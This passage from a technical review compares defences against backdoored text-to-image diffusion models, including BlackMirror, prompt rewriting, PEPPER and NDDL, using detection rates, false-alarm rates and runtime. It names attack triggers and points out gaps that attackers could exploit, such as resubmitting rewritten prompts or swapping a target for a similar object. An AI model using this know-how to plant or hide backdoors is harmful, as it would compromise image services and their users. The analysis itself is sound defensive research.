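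Removing only safe objects is meant to keep the trigger in the prompt. This works for "beautiful cat" because the cat is lost from the image, so the word "cat" stays in every variant. It is less reliable when the trigger is part of the name of an object that the model draws correctly. For Rickrolling, Li and colleagues list the test prompt "A dog sitting in a canôe on a lake", in which the "ô" is the trigger. If the backdoor changes only the style, the canoe still appears and counts as safe, so a variant can lose the trigger along with the canoe. BlackMirror detected every successful trigger in both tests of Rickrolling's style version, so this weakness evidently had little effect there.

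BlackMirror also uses the vision-language model to check the same images for regions that look pasted in and to identify their artistic style. It flags the prompt if the object, patch or style check finds a persistent deviation that the prompt doesn't explain. For patches and styles, a "yes" only has to be more likely than a "no", so they don't have to reach 0.999.

### Results on eight backdoors

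Li and colleagues ran all their tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5. A language model wrote the prompts in the style of Flickr captions, and half of them contained a trigger.

| Backdoor | BlackMirror F1 | UFID F1 | CLIP F1 | BlackMirror false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, dog becomes cat | 87.0% | 66.7% | 56.0% | 14.3% |
| EvilEdit, cat becomes zebra | 85.7% | 60.9% | 73.7% | 10.3% |
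| Personalization, dog becomes cat | 97.8% | 63.0% | 82.8% | 0.0% |
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt version | 98.0% | 94.6% | 82.8% | 4.0% |
| VillanDiffusion, fixed image | 80.0% | 90.9% | 75.8% | 28.1% |
| BadT2I, pasted patch | 90.6% | 68.9% | 50.0% | 16.0% |
| Rickrolling, black-and-white style | 90.9% | 62.5% | 65.3% | 20.0% |
| BadT2I, black-and-white style | 85.7% | 71.0% | 38.1% | 28.0% |
| Average | 89.5% | 72.3% | 65.6% | 15.1% |

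BlackMirror outperforms UFID on every backdoor except VillanDiffusion, which produces a fixed image, the ideal case for UFID. It also does much better than its own vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, which had an average F1 of 69.3% when used directly. Using CLIP to compare separate image regions with the prompt gave 71.1%. The gain therefore comes mostly from listing elements and checking that deviations persist.

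A second set of tests used other targets, such as a pixel-art style and a clock instead of a backpack. F1 averaged 88.5% and the false-positive rate averaged 11.0%. These results are reassuring because Li and colleagues chose the 0.999 threshold by comparing results on the original targets.

The false-positive rates are uncertain. The paper describes 200 prompts for each target, but the printed percentages are consistent with only about 50 prompts per test. The 0% for Personalization would then mean no false alarms among 27 benign prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of around 10%. The paper's text also gives rates below 5% for BadT2I and EvilEdit, but its results list 14.3% and 10.3%.

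The poor result on VillanDiffusion may be due to how the prompts were labelled. Li and colleagues counted a triggered prompt as benign if the attacker's target did not appear in its image. The percentages fit 18 successful triggers and 32 prompts counted as benign, which would include seven whose triggers failed. BlackMirror flagged nine of the 32. If those nine included all seven failed triggers, it wrongly flagged only two of the 25 prompts without a trigger, or 8%. The rate was also 8% in the test with a second fixed image, where all the triggers seem to have worked.

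BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, compared with 24.0 seconds for UFID. Most of that time went into generating images. On average, only about three suspicious elements per prompt remained for the vision-language model to check.

### Telling a backdoor from an ordinary mistake

Stable Diffusion v1.5 makes many mistakes without any backdoor. Ghosh and colleagues measured how often its images were right on six kinds of simple prompt:

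| Request | Correct images |
|---|---|
| One object | 97% |
| One object in a given colour | 76% |
| Two objects | 38% |
| Two, three or four of one object | 35% |
| Two objects in different colours | 6% |
| Two objects in a given position | 4% |

A detector that flagged every missing object would therefore raise an alarm on most benign prompts that ask for two objects. Flagging extra objects would cause more false alarms, since a short caption never mentions everything in a picture. When Li and colleagues turned off MirrorVerify, the false-positive rate averaged 93.1% and was 100% for seven of the eight backdoors.

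MirrorVerify lowers this to 15.1%, and the way it removes objects helps explain why. Suppose a clean model receives a prompt for a cat and a backpack but draws only the cat. Some variants of the prompt will leave out the cat, and a backpack alone is much easier to draw. One image that clearly shows the backpack is enough to bring the score below 0.999 and clear the prompt. A backdoor that replaces the backpack with a clock would still do so with the easier prompt.

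BlackMirror also avoids many false alarms because its object check compares only which objects are present. It doesn't penalise a wrong number, colour or position, which are among the things Stable Diffusion v1.5 gets wrong most often.

Generating more images generally lowered the false-positive rate. Using five new images instead of one reduced it from 56.3% to 28.1% for VillanDiffusion and from 25.0% to 14.3% for the dog-to-cat version of BadT2I. But for the style version of Rickrolling, it was 20% in both cases. Those false alarms probably persisted because they came from something that the vision-language model found in nearly every image.

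Other benign deviations can persist for the same reason. "A man surfing at sunset" mentions neither a wave nor a surfboard, but almost every image will show both, even if a variant of the prompt leaves out the man. A model might also consistently produce the wrong thing for a rare word. Li and colleagues don't break down the remaining false alarms by cause, so it is unclear how common such cases are.

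A stricter threshold is unlikely to reduce false positives. Raising it from 0.999 to 0.9999 left the false-positive rates for the dog-to-cat version of BadT2I and for EvilEdit unchanged, but recall fell from about 90% to 50% for BadT2I and from 85.7% to 81.0% for EvilEdit.

Newer image models should cause fewer false alarms on simple prompts. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best scores on the GenEval tests have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90, compared with 0.43 for Stable Diffusion v1.5. Hard prompts remain a problem. On 801 deliberately difficult ones, the best text-to-image model, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in only 23.9% of the images that could be scored. BlackMirror's false-positive rate on models like this is unknown.

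The vision-language model also makes errors, which Li and colleagues name as their method's main limitation. In Hu and colleagues' evaluation, answers to easy yes-or-no questions about images matched people's answers 94.7% of the time. Asking three times and taking the majority raised this only to 95.3%, so most of the errors were consistent. If BlackMirror's questions had the same error rate and the errors were independent, all five answers about a real deviation would be right only about 76% of the time. BlackMirror's average recall of 95.4% suggests that its questions are easier. It also has two chances to catch a swapped object, by detecting either the zebra or the missing cat.

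### Changes that the comparison can miss

BlackMirror did worst on the motorbike example that Guan and colleagues had used to motivate their CLIP score. When BadT2I replaced motorbikes with bikes, BlackMirror detected only 52% of the successful triggers and wrongly flagged 20% of the benign prompts. The likely reason is that its language model must treat two names as the same if they are synonyms, if one is a subset of the other, or if the objects look alike in most images. "Bike" can mean a motorbike, so the swap may never count as a deviation.

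A looser rule reduces false alarms, such as when the prompt contains "puppy" and the image list contains "dog". But it makes it easier to miss an attack that replaces one object with a similar one. In the stop-sign attack that Wang and colleagues describe, the vision-language model might list a speed-limit sign simply as "sign", which would match "stop sign" in the prompt.

In BlackMirror's style check, the vision-language model chooses from oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art, or answers "none". The tests used only styles on this list (black-and-white, pixel art and oil painting), so the F1 scores of 85.7% to 98.0% don't measure how well BlackMirror would detect other styles, such as stained glass or comic book. The operator could extend the list, but would have to guess which styles an attacker might choose.

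The patch check doesn't require knowing what the patch shows. It reached an F1 of 90.6% on a picture of a tower and 89.3% on another patch, with false-positive rates of 16% and 24%. But it depends on the patch looking out of place, so it could miss a small logo on a shirt and might flag a benign collage. The object check might catch the logo if the vision-language model lists it, but the paper doesn't test patches that blend in.

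A comparison that ignores number, colour and position could miss a backdoor that changes any of these without changing which objects appear. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, built backdoors that alter only details the prompt doesn't specify, so the image still satisfies the request.

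## Rewriting every prompt before generation

Some defences rewrite every prompt before the model processes it, aiming to change any trigger enough that it no longer activates the backdoor. Rewriting needs no threshold and no access to the model's weights. UFID also alters prompts, but it adds random phrases and leaves the trigger in place, because its test works only if the backdoor activates.

The main drawback of rewriting is that the operator doesn't learn which prompts contained a trigger, or whether any did. The operator therefore has no evidence that the model is backdoored and no trigger to report to the site that hosts it. The backdoor also stays in the model, so triggers still work when anyone runs it without the rewriting step.

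Flagged prompts can also be used to repair the model, but an operator who only rewrites prompts has none to work with. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), who introduced TNC-Detect in *Backdoor Sentinel*, create variants of a flagged prompt that still contain the trigger and retrain the model on them. They report that this disabled an average of 98.5% of triggered prompts.

### Small edits to characters and words

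Chew and colleagues, who had noticed that Textual Inversion shows no assimilation, proposed a defence that needs neither attention maps nor a detector. It edits the text in three stages before the text encoder receives it:

1. It replaces look-alike characters. A dictionary maps non-Latin characters to the English letters they resemble. If the "o" in "house" is really an Armenian letter, the program puts a Latin "o" in its place.
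2. It replaces some words with synonyms or translates them. "Beautiful car" might become "beautiful automobile", and "white cat" might become "white gato", using the Spanish word for "cat".
3. It makes random character edits, such as deleting or inserting a letter. "Beautiful car" might become "beautful car".

Optional constraints stop the program from editing the same word twice, changing very common words, or choosing a replacement whose word embedding is too far from the original's.

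The first stage does almost no harm to English prompts, which rarely contain look-alike characters. It could damage prompts in Russian or Greek, where the same characters are ordinary letters. It also leaves characters outside its dictionary unchanged. The invisible character in BadT2I doesn't resemble any letter, so the program would need a separate rule to delete it. Chew and colleagues did not test BadT2I.

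The defence was tested on Stable Diffusion v1.4 against three attacks, with two triggers for each. The FID columns are for images generated from benign captions.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Either of two look-alikes of "o" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 41.36 | 31.25 |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 37.97 | 31.13 |
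| Textual Inversion | "[V]" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 41.85 | 31.07 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 0.99 | 0.28 | 28.92 | 22.73 |
| VillanDiffusion | "mignneko" | 1.00 | 0.30 | 38.67 | 26.12 |

The Rickrolling result is almost guaranteed, because the first stage removes any trigger character in its dictionary. The Textual Inversion result is more informative. The backdoored model drew a Chow Chow dog for "beautiful car", but it drew a car when just the "i" was missing.

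VillanDiffusion still succeeded about 28% of the time. That rate may be acceptable if a user triggers the backdoor by accident, but rewriting offers little protection when the user is the attacker. If success depends on which random edits the program makes, the attacker can resubmit the prompt. Five attempts, each with a 28% chance, would produce the target at least once with probability $1-0.72^5$, or about 81%.

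### Different settings for each attack

Chew and colleagues used different settings for each attack. Against Rickrolling, the program could edit half the words and had to keep replacements close to the original in meaning. Against "latte coffee", it edited every word with no constraints. Against "mignneko", it used only synonyms. None of the listed settings include translation, so the results don't show whether translation helps.

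They explain that separate settings preserve more of a prompt's meaning. They consider a single setting feasible and closer to real use, but leave the search for one to future work. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't choose among these settings. Using the harshest one on every prompt would damage benign prompts the most, while a milder one might let more VillanDiffusion triggers through. The table therefore shows how well the defence works when the defender already knows the attack.

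A test by Lin and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. They ran the defence with synonym replacement only, on Stable Diffusion v1.5, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the target appeared. They report changes in attack success, which give the following values:

| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, whole-prompt version | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| Textual Inversion | 88.7% | 40.0% |
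| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 45.0% |
| BadT2I, dog becomes cat | 40.3% | 83.3% |

Synonyms gave no protection against Rickrolling, which the look-alike dictionary stops completely. Lin and colleagues don't explain why BadT2I became twice as successful. Several of the results are round numbers, so they may come from few images. Even so, the test doesn't support relying on synonyms alone.

### Why a neighbouring word might be safe

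Chew and colleagues attribute the success of small edits to the trigger's position among the text embeddings. Before a Textual Inversion attack, "beautiful car" lies close to phrases such as "beautiful automobile". The attack moves "beautiful car" next to "chow chow" and leaves its old neighbours where they were. Replacing the trigger with one of those neighbours therefore roughly restores the meaning the user intended.

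The evidence is a pair of two-dimensional plots for each of two attacks. Such plots show which points are close together, but they distort larger distances. The account also fits Rickrolling less well, because in the plots for that attack the trigger character did not start out close to the Latin "o". The Latin letter is a safe replacement simply because the attacker didn't make it a trigger.

VillanDiffusion leaves the text encoder unchanged, so the attack can't move the trigger's embedding away from its neighbours. For this attack, Chew and colleagues point instead to the attention maps, which the trigger no longer dominates after the edit. The unchanged encoder may explain why the defence works less well against VillanDiffusion, because a misspelled or substituted trigger can still have an embedding close to the original, and the altered U-Net may respond to both.

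The same problem should arise with EvilEdit. It changes the weights that turn embeddings into keys and values, and similar embeddings give similar keys and values. An edit designed for "beautiful cat" will therefore affect nearby phrases to some extent, unless the attacker prevents it. Whether a nearby phrase is safe depends on whether the attack moved the trigger's embedding or changed how the U-Net processes the whole region around it.

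### What the edits do to benign prompts

Rewriting changes benign prompts too, so its main drawback is the harm it does to ordinary users' images. Chew and colleagues measured this harm with the FID on 3,000 benign captions from CelebA-Dialog, a set of celebrity face descriptions. The FID improved in every test, and they concluded that the disruption to the captions' meaning was acceptable.

The FID can't support that conclusion, because it compares whole sets of images and doesn't use the captions. Suppose one caption asks for a bald man with glasses and another for a young woman with a fringe, and the model swaps the two pictures. Both captions now have the wrong image, but the set of images is the same, so the FID is too. A defence that lost most of the details in the captions could still get a good FID if the model kept drawing realistic and varied faces. In the "latte coffee" test, the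 FID improved from 28.92 to 22.73 even though the program edited every word without constraints, so the improvement is weak evidence that the captions were preserved.

However, rewriting can lower scores that measure how well each image matches its original prompt. Zhang and colleagues applied look-alike replacement, synonyms and random edits to every word. The average CLIP score for benign prompts fell from 23.41 to 13.27. The score from BLIP, another network that rates how well an image fits a text, fell from 60.84 to 3.26. The perturbed prompts also produced corrupted images on a clean model, so the edits caused the damage. In the same test, a trigger carried by sentence structure still had an attack success rate of about 35% after the word-level edits.

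Zhang and colleagues were testing their own attack and chose a harsh setting, so their result is probably close to the worst case. When Lin and colleagues used only synonyms, the share of "yes" answers to GPT-4o's questions about benign images changed by at most 0.22 percentage points across four attacks. If the questions came from the original prompts, this is good evidence that mild edits preserve content. However, the FID of their VillanDiffusion model rose from about 29 to 139, whereas Chew and colleagues saw FID fall. The effect on image quality depends on the settings, and perhaps on the captions.

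Text-to-video models show a similar trade-off. *BadVideo* (2025) describes tests that inserted characters into prompts, covered parts of them and swapped other parts. Light edits did not remove the backdoor, while heavy ones destroyed much of what the user had asked for.

### Rewriting by appearance instead of meaning

*PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a later defence from the same group, moves further from the original wording. It uses the language model GPT-4.1 to replace the words of a prompt with others that differ in meaning but should look the same in a picture. For example, "latte" becomes "beige beverage".

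They give two reasons for this design. First, a backdoor can affect the trigger's neighbours as well as the trigger. In an EvilEdit model with the trigger "beautiful cat", the prompt "a photo of a pretty neko" still produced the attacker's zebra, although it contains neither trigger word ("neko" is Japanese for "cat"). A replacement therefore has to be far enough from the trigger to fall outside the affected region. This contradicts the group's earlier view that neighbours are safe, but the difference can be explained if neighbours are safer when the attack changes the text encoder than when it changes the U-Net.

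The second reason is that some attacks work less well in long prompts. PEPPER therefore also adds small details that shouldn't change what the user asked for. Chew and colleagues argue that a trigger gets less attention when the prompt has more tokens. If $M$ tokens share the attention at an image position equally, each gets $1/M$, so a one-token trigger would get 0.20 of the attention among five tokens but only 0.04 among 25.

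The argument that a longer prompt dilutes attention to the trigger is weak because tokens don't share attention equally. A trigger that scores much higher than the other tokens keeps most of the weight however many there are. Prompts are also padded to a fixed length, so a longer prompt replaces padding tokens with words instead of adding tokens. The extra words therefore dilute the trigger only if they draw more attention away from it than the padding did.

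The procedure itself is short:

1. The program inserts the user's prompt into a fixed instruction.
2. The instruction explains "sensory synonyms" with an example borrowed from a method for evading image filters, in which "watermelon juice" stands for "blood".
3. It asks GPT-4.1 for a slightly longer sentence that uses such synonyms and adds unobtrusive details.
4. The image model receives only the new sentence.

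The procedure relies on GPT-4.1 to follow the instruction and never measures whether the new sentence is far from the old one in meaning or close to it in appearance.

The published examples show how rewriting can go wrong. "A photo of beautiful car" became a long description of a "stunning metallic chariot" on a city street, which could lead a model to draw an actual chariot. "A photo of sks", in which "sks" is a VillanDiffusion trigger, became a picture of sporting rifles on a workbench, because SKS is also the name of a rifle. People who personalise a model often use "sks" to name their own dog or face, so PEPPER could replace that subject with a weapon. In another example, a prompt about a person on a bed became a wooden workstation by a window, with no person or bed, though the paper may have paired the wrong captions.

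### How well PEPPER works

Chew and colleagues tested short prompts, consisting of "a photo of" plus the trigger, and long prompts, made by adding the trigger to 100 captions from MS-COCO. The table gives attack success, measured with CLIP.

| Attack | Trigger | Short, no defence | Short, PEPPER | Long, no defence | Long, PEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | First look-alike "o" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
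| Rickrolling | Second look-alike "o" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Textual Inversion | "beautiful car" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Textual Inversion | "[V]" | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| VillanDiffusion | "latte coffee" | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| VillanDiffusion | "sks" | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| VillanDiffusion | "[V]" | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
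| EvilEdit | "mb pen" | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

PEPPER stops Rickrolling and Textual Inversion almost completely, but so did the earlier edits. Its clearest failure is "latte coffee", the trigger that the paper uses to explain the method. In one long prompt, GPT-4.1 turned the phrase into a cup of creamy, caramel-coloured steamed milk, which describes a latte accurately and is apparently still close enough to activate the backdoor in many cases. The earlier method reduced attack success with this trigger to 0.28, but only at its harshest setting. An advantage of PEPPER is that it uses the same instruction for every attack.

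The long-prompt results for EvilEdit are weak evidence about PEPPER, because the attack had already failed without PEPPER. They are also a poor guide to how EvilEdit behaves in real prompts, because the published examples put the trigger in a separate fragment after the caption. For example, "beautiful cat" follows a sentence that has nothing to do with cats. EvilEdit worked far more often in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so the drop may come from both the trigger's awkward placement and the prompt's length.

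Chew and colleagues checked the automatic judgments of attack success on 200 images. Three people judged whether the attacker's target appeared, and their majority view agreed with CLIP on 99% of the images and with GPT-4o on 98.5%. This makes the success rates fairly trustworthy, but nobody was asked whether the images matched the users' original prompts.

The paper again measures benign quality with the FID. With long prompts, PEPPER raised the FID by 7.6 to 10.4 points, depending on the backdoor. For Rickrolling, for example, it rose from 23.38 to 31.76. With short prompts, the FID more than doubled for six of the nine triggers. The earlier edits lowered the FID, but that was on captions of faces, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

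Chew and colleagues attribute the large increases on short prompts mainly to small changes in style. A prompt for a beautiful car, for example, leaves the lighting and composition open, and PEPPER fills them in. This is plausible, and it shows that the FID can penalise harmless changes as well as miss harmful ones. But someone who asks for a plain photo of a car may not want a sunlit city street added. The additions could also push some of the user's own words past the text encoder's limit if the original prompt is already long.

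Even a perfect rewriter may preserve the trigger if the backdoor is tied to meaning, like the one in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, because the rewrite keeps the prompt's meaning.

### Rewriting only flagged prompts

An operator could avoid much of the harm to benign prompts by running a detector first and rewriting only the prompts it flags. Users whose benign prompts were flagged by mistake would then get a slightly different picture instead of a refusal, and the operator would still be alerted to suspicious prompts.

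A system that rewrites only the prompts a detector flags lets missed triggers through unchanged. Suppose the detector catches 90% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones, and rewriting stops 97% of the triggers it receives. Out of 100 triggered prompts, 10 get past the detector and about three more survive the rewriting, so about 13 succeed. Rewriting every prompt would let only three succeed, but it would alter all of 1,000 benign prompts instead of 50.

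The rewriting could also be limited to the suspicious words. NDDL, the detector by Li and colleagues that learns how benign generation normally develops, already makes the necessary substitutions to locate a trigger. For a flagged prompt $p$ with anomaly score $S(p)$, it replaces word $i$ with each of several words $v$ that carry little meaning and computes

$$C_i=S(p)-\operatorname{median}_v\, S\big(p^{(i\to v)}\big)$$

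where $p^{(i\to v)}$ is the prompt after the replacement. If a prompt scores 5.0 and replacing "latte" gives scores of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.6, then $C_i$ is 3.7, and NDDL marks "latte" as part of the trigger if that exceeds a threshold. Replacing a harmless word should leave the score near 5.0. To avoid substitutes that disturb the score by themselves, Li and colleagues first try them on benign prompts and keep only those that change it little.

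NDDL found every token of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger, 98.5% with a trigger of several tokens, 96.0% with a special character and 89.2% with a sentence. A program could replace those tokens and generate the image from the edited prompt. But Li and colleagues set out to detect and locate triggers, and these figures don't measure whether the resulting images are free of the attacker's content or still match the request.

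How much of the user's request is lost depends on the trigger. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) argues that triggers usually have nothing to do with the rest of the prompt, so removing them doesn't affect the output. That holds for an invisible character or "mignneko". But if the trigger is "beautiful cat", removing it also removes the subject of the picture. Replacing it with a phrase that describes a similar image, such as "elegant feline", would be better, provided the new phrase doesn't also activate the backdoor.

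The closest experiment so far is in *PEPPER*, but Chew and colleagues used the opposite order, rewriting every prompt before passing it to T2IShield or UFID. Adding UFID cut attack success for "latte coffee" in long prompts from 0.81 with PEPPER alone to 0.09. UFID alone reached 0.00 on this trigger, so the combination is useful mainly against attacks that UFID misses, such as Rickrolling and Textual Inversion. The paper also reports that the combination stopped every attack on short prompts. That holds when GPT-4o is used to check the images, but CLIP still detected the target in 30% of the images for "beautiful cat".

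This order keeps the drawbacks of rewriting every prompt and loses much of the benefit of an alarm. If rewriting disables a trigger, the detector can't flag it, so the operator learns only about the triggers that survive. The FID results are also puzzling. With long prompts, PEPPER followed by T2IShield had an FID of 23.31 on a Rickrolling model, compared with 31.76 for PEPPER alone and 23.38 with no defence. Adding a detector shouldn't undo the effects of rewriting, so the benign images in the combined test may have come from the original captions.

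Neither these experiments nor those on NDDL test a system that rewrites only flagged prompts. Such a test would have to count successful attacks among all triggered prompts, including those the detector missed. It would also have to compare the images from wrongly flagged prompts with the original prompts.

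## False alarms, running cost and prior knowledge compared

Four teams have each compared a new detector of their own with older ones. Wang and colleagues tested DAA, Zhai and colleagues tested NaviT2I, Li and colleagues tested SET, and Wang and colleagues (a separate team) tested TNC-Detect. In each test, the team's own detector had the highest average AUC. A dash means the test didn't include that detector.

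| Detector | DAA test | NaviT2I test | TNC-Detect test | SET test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 0.800 | 0.662 | 0.546 | 0.645 |
| CDA | 0.783 | 0.780 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| UFID | 0.773 | 0.693 | 0.648 | 0.457 |
| DAA-S | 0.877 | – | – | 0.860 |
| NaviT2I | – | 0.963 | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| TNC-Detect | – | – | 0.908 | – |
| SET | – | – | – | 0.951 |

The columns differ partly because the tests used different attacks. The TNC-Detect test left out Rickrolling, the attack FTT and CDA detect best, so their averages there are low. NaviT2I's lower average in the same test is largely due to the Personalization backdoor, on which its AUC was 0.658, compared with 0.998 in its developers' test. The DreamBooth backdoor in this test mostly disturbs the middle and later steps, but NaviT2I uses only the first step.

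Results for single attacks are easier to compare. This table gives the lowest and highest AUC for each detector across the four tests:

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 0.954 to 1.000 | 0.733 to 0.889 | 0.363 to 0.571 |
| CDA | 0.941 to 0.999 | 0.859 to 0.980 | 0.450 to 0.645 |
| UFID | 0.374 to 0.983 | 0.957 to 0.999 | 0.427 to 0.531 |
| DAA-S | 0.960 to 0.998 | 0.820 to 0.995 | 0.766 to 0.802 |
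| NaviT2I | 0.999 | 0.989 to 1.000 | 0.708 to 0.855 |

All ranges in the Rickrolling column exclude the version that changes only a style or attribute. The teams agree that FTT, CDA and UFID are little or no better than guessing on EvilEdit, where no detector in any of the four tests exceeded 0.855. The teams disagree most about UFID on Rickrolling. The DAA team gave UFID 15 variations per prompt instead of the usual four. The extra images may have helped it reach 0.983, but they alone are unlikely to explain why it scored as low as 0.374 in another test.

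All of these comparisons come from teams with their own detector to promote. BackdoorDM, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, is the closest thing to a shared test. Li and colleagues followed its framework to set up their attacks, but they too were comparing rivals with their own method, BlackMirror. Lin and colleagues' test of synonym replacement was closer to an independent check, and the defence did much worse there than in its developers' own tests.

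### F1 scores and misplaced thresholds

Wang and colleagues also reported F1 scores for the DAA test, using thresholds fixed beforehand. The last row shows what a program would score if it flagged every prompt.

| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | EvilEdit | IBA | BadT2I | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | 96.9% | 80.0% | 7.8% | 0.7% | 22.2% | 41.5% |
| CDA | 97.6% | 88.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |
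| UFID | 81.8% | 65.7% | 19.7% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 34.5% |
| DAA-I | 95.7% | 95.2% | 75.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| DAA-S | 99.0% | 96.5% | 74.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% | 79.5% |
| Flag everything | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Flagging every prompt scores higher than the average of each of the three older detectors. It also beats both versions of DAA on BadT2I, and on IBA it beats DAA-I and ties with DAA-S.

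The tie makes DAA-S look worse than it probably is. A detector that catches half of the triggered prompts and raises no false alarms also has an F1 of 66.7%. The AUC helps to tell the two cases apart. With recall $R$ and false-positive rate $f$, the F1 in a balanced test is

$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+R+f}$$

so an F1 of 66.7% means that $R=(1+f)/2$. Every benign prompt that the detector flagged must have looked more suspicious than every triggered prompt that it missed. At least a share $f(1-R)$ of all triggered-benign pairs is therefore in the wrong order, which gives

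$$\mathrm{AUC}\le 1-f(1-R)$$

DAA-S had an AUC of 0.975 on IBA, so $f$ must be either below about 5% or above about 95%. The lower range is much more likely because DAA-S uses the same threshold for Rickrolling, where its F1 of 99.0% is possible only if it wrongly flagged at most 2.1% of benign prompts. On IBA, it probably caught slightly more than half of the backdoored prompts with few false alarms, which is far more useful than flagging every prompt.

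The same calculation explains UFID's F1 of 65.7% on VillanDiffusion. Combined with its AUC of 0.994, this score implies that UFID caught about half of the triggered prompts and wrongly flagged no more than 1.3% of the benign ones. Its threshold of 0.776, set using 3,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, was too strict for this test.

FTT's threshold was even further off on IBA. Its F1 of 0.7% means it caught roughly one triggered prompt in 280, although FTT's AUC was 0.941. If the scores of benign and triggered prompts followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an F1 of about 87%, and a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts would catch about 72% of triggered ones.

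A defender could set such a threshold without knowing the attack, by scoring benign prompts on the downloaded model and flagging anything more suspicious than 95% of them. This would also correct for models whose benign prompts score unusually low or high. It wouldn't help when a backdoor reverses the order of the scores, as IBA did to CDA in the SET test.

The F1 comparison also gives DAA an advantage, because it is the only method whose thresholds were set using all five attacks. DAA-S leads FTT by 38 percentage points in average F1 but by only 0.077 in average AUC, so much of the F1 lead probably comes from how the thresholds were set.

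### How many alarms would be real

Most of these papers don't print false-positive rates, but precision and recall are enough to calculate them when the test has equal numbers of triggered and benign prompts. With precision $P$,

$$f=\frac{R(1-P)}{P}$$

Wang and colleagues reported a recall of 97.8% and a precision of 92.5% for FTT on Rickrolling, so $f$ is 0.978 × 0.075 / 0.925, or about 8%. The next table applies the formula to both T2IShield tests, then to a hypothetical service that receives 100,000 prompts, of which 100 contain a trigger. This share of one in 1,000 is only an illustration, because the true share in live traffic is unknown.

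| Detector and model | False-positive rate | Triggers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTT, Rickrolling | 8% | 98 | 7,900 | 1.2% |
| FTT, VillanDiffusion | 49% | 96 | 49,100 | 0.2% |
| CDA, Rickrolling | 3% | 86 | 3,000 | 2.8% |
| CDA, VillanDiffusion | 23% | 95 | 23,400 | 0.4% |

Even in the best of these cases, about 35 of every 36 alarms would be false. Individual users would notice too, because at a false-positive rate of 8%, someone who submits 20 benign prompts has an 81% chance of having at least one flagged, if the errors are independent.

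For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1%. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 benign prompts, even if the detector raises no false alarms on them. The NaviT2I, TNC-Detect and SET tests used about 500 benign prompts for each backdoor.

BlackMirror's developers, Li and colleagues, did print false-positive rates for several detectors, each at its own threshold:

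| Detector | Average rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| GrainPS | 8.1% | 0.9%, 17.3% |
| NaviT2I | 9.3% | 4.0%, 18.0% |
| BlackMirror | 15.1% | 0.0%, 28.1% |
| CLIP similarity | 42.5% | 28.0%, 64.0% |
| T2IShield | 45.3% | 26.7%, 73.3% |
| UFID | 48.8% | 0.0%, 68.4% |

These rates are less comparable than they look. The GrainPS precision and recall match those in Xu and colleagues' own paper and cover only four attacks, so this row appears to be copied from it. Several T2IShield percentages are consistent with a test on just 15 benign prompts, where one false alarm changes the rate by almost seven percentage points.

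The NaviT2I figure is more believable, because its threshold should flag about 11.5% of benign prompts if their scores follow a bell curve. The rate still varies between models. In Zhai and colleagues' test on the whole-prompt version of Rickrolling, NaviT2I had an accuracy of 91.2% and an AUC of 0.999. Both results are possible only if the false-positive rate was either below 1% or about 17%. A stricter threshold raised the accuracy by more than two points, so the rate must have been about 17%.

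None of the papers on T2IShield, DAA, NaviT2I, TNC-Detect, BlackMirror and SET reports recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, in its main results. A high AUC doesn't guarantee high recall at these rates. Suppose that 2% of benign prompts look more suspicious than every triggered prompt, and the rest look less suspicious. The AUC is then 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of benign prompts catches no triggered prompts. Under the bell-curve assumption, FTT's AUC of 0.941 on IBA would mean a recall of about 46% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 19% at 0.1%.

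### Time to a verdict and time added

Wang and colleagues measured how long each detector takes to classify a prompt on an RTX 4090 graphics card: 3.18 seconds for FTT and 0.32 seconds for DAA-I. FTT spends nearly all of that time generating the image, which the user is waiting for anyway.

The table shows the two kinds of cost separately. The third column applies if the program continues from the work it has already done on the user's image.

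| Detector | Work before a verdict | Extra work if the prompt passes | Time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTT | One image (50 steps) | Less than 0.01 seconds | 3.18 s (RTX 4090), 7.45 s (RTX 3090) |
| CDA | One image (50 steps) | About 0.01 seconds | 3.21 s (RTX 4090), 7.47 s (RTX 3090) |
| DAA-I | 5 steps | Less than 0.001 seconds | 0.32 s (RTX 4090) |
| DAA-S | 6 steps | 0.04 seconds | 0.41 s (RTX 4090) |
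| NaviT2I | About 7 steps | About 6 steps | 1.24 s (RTX 3090) |
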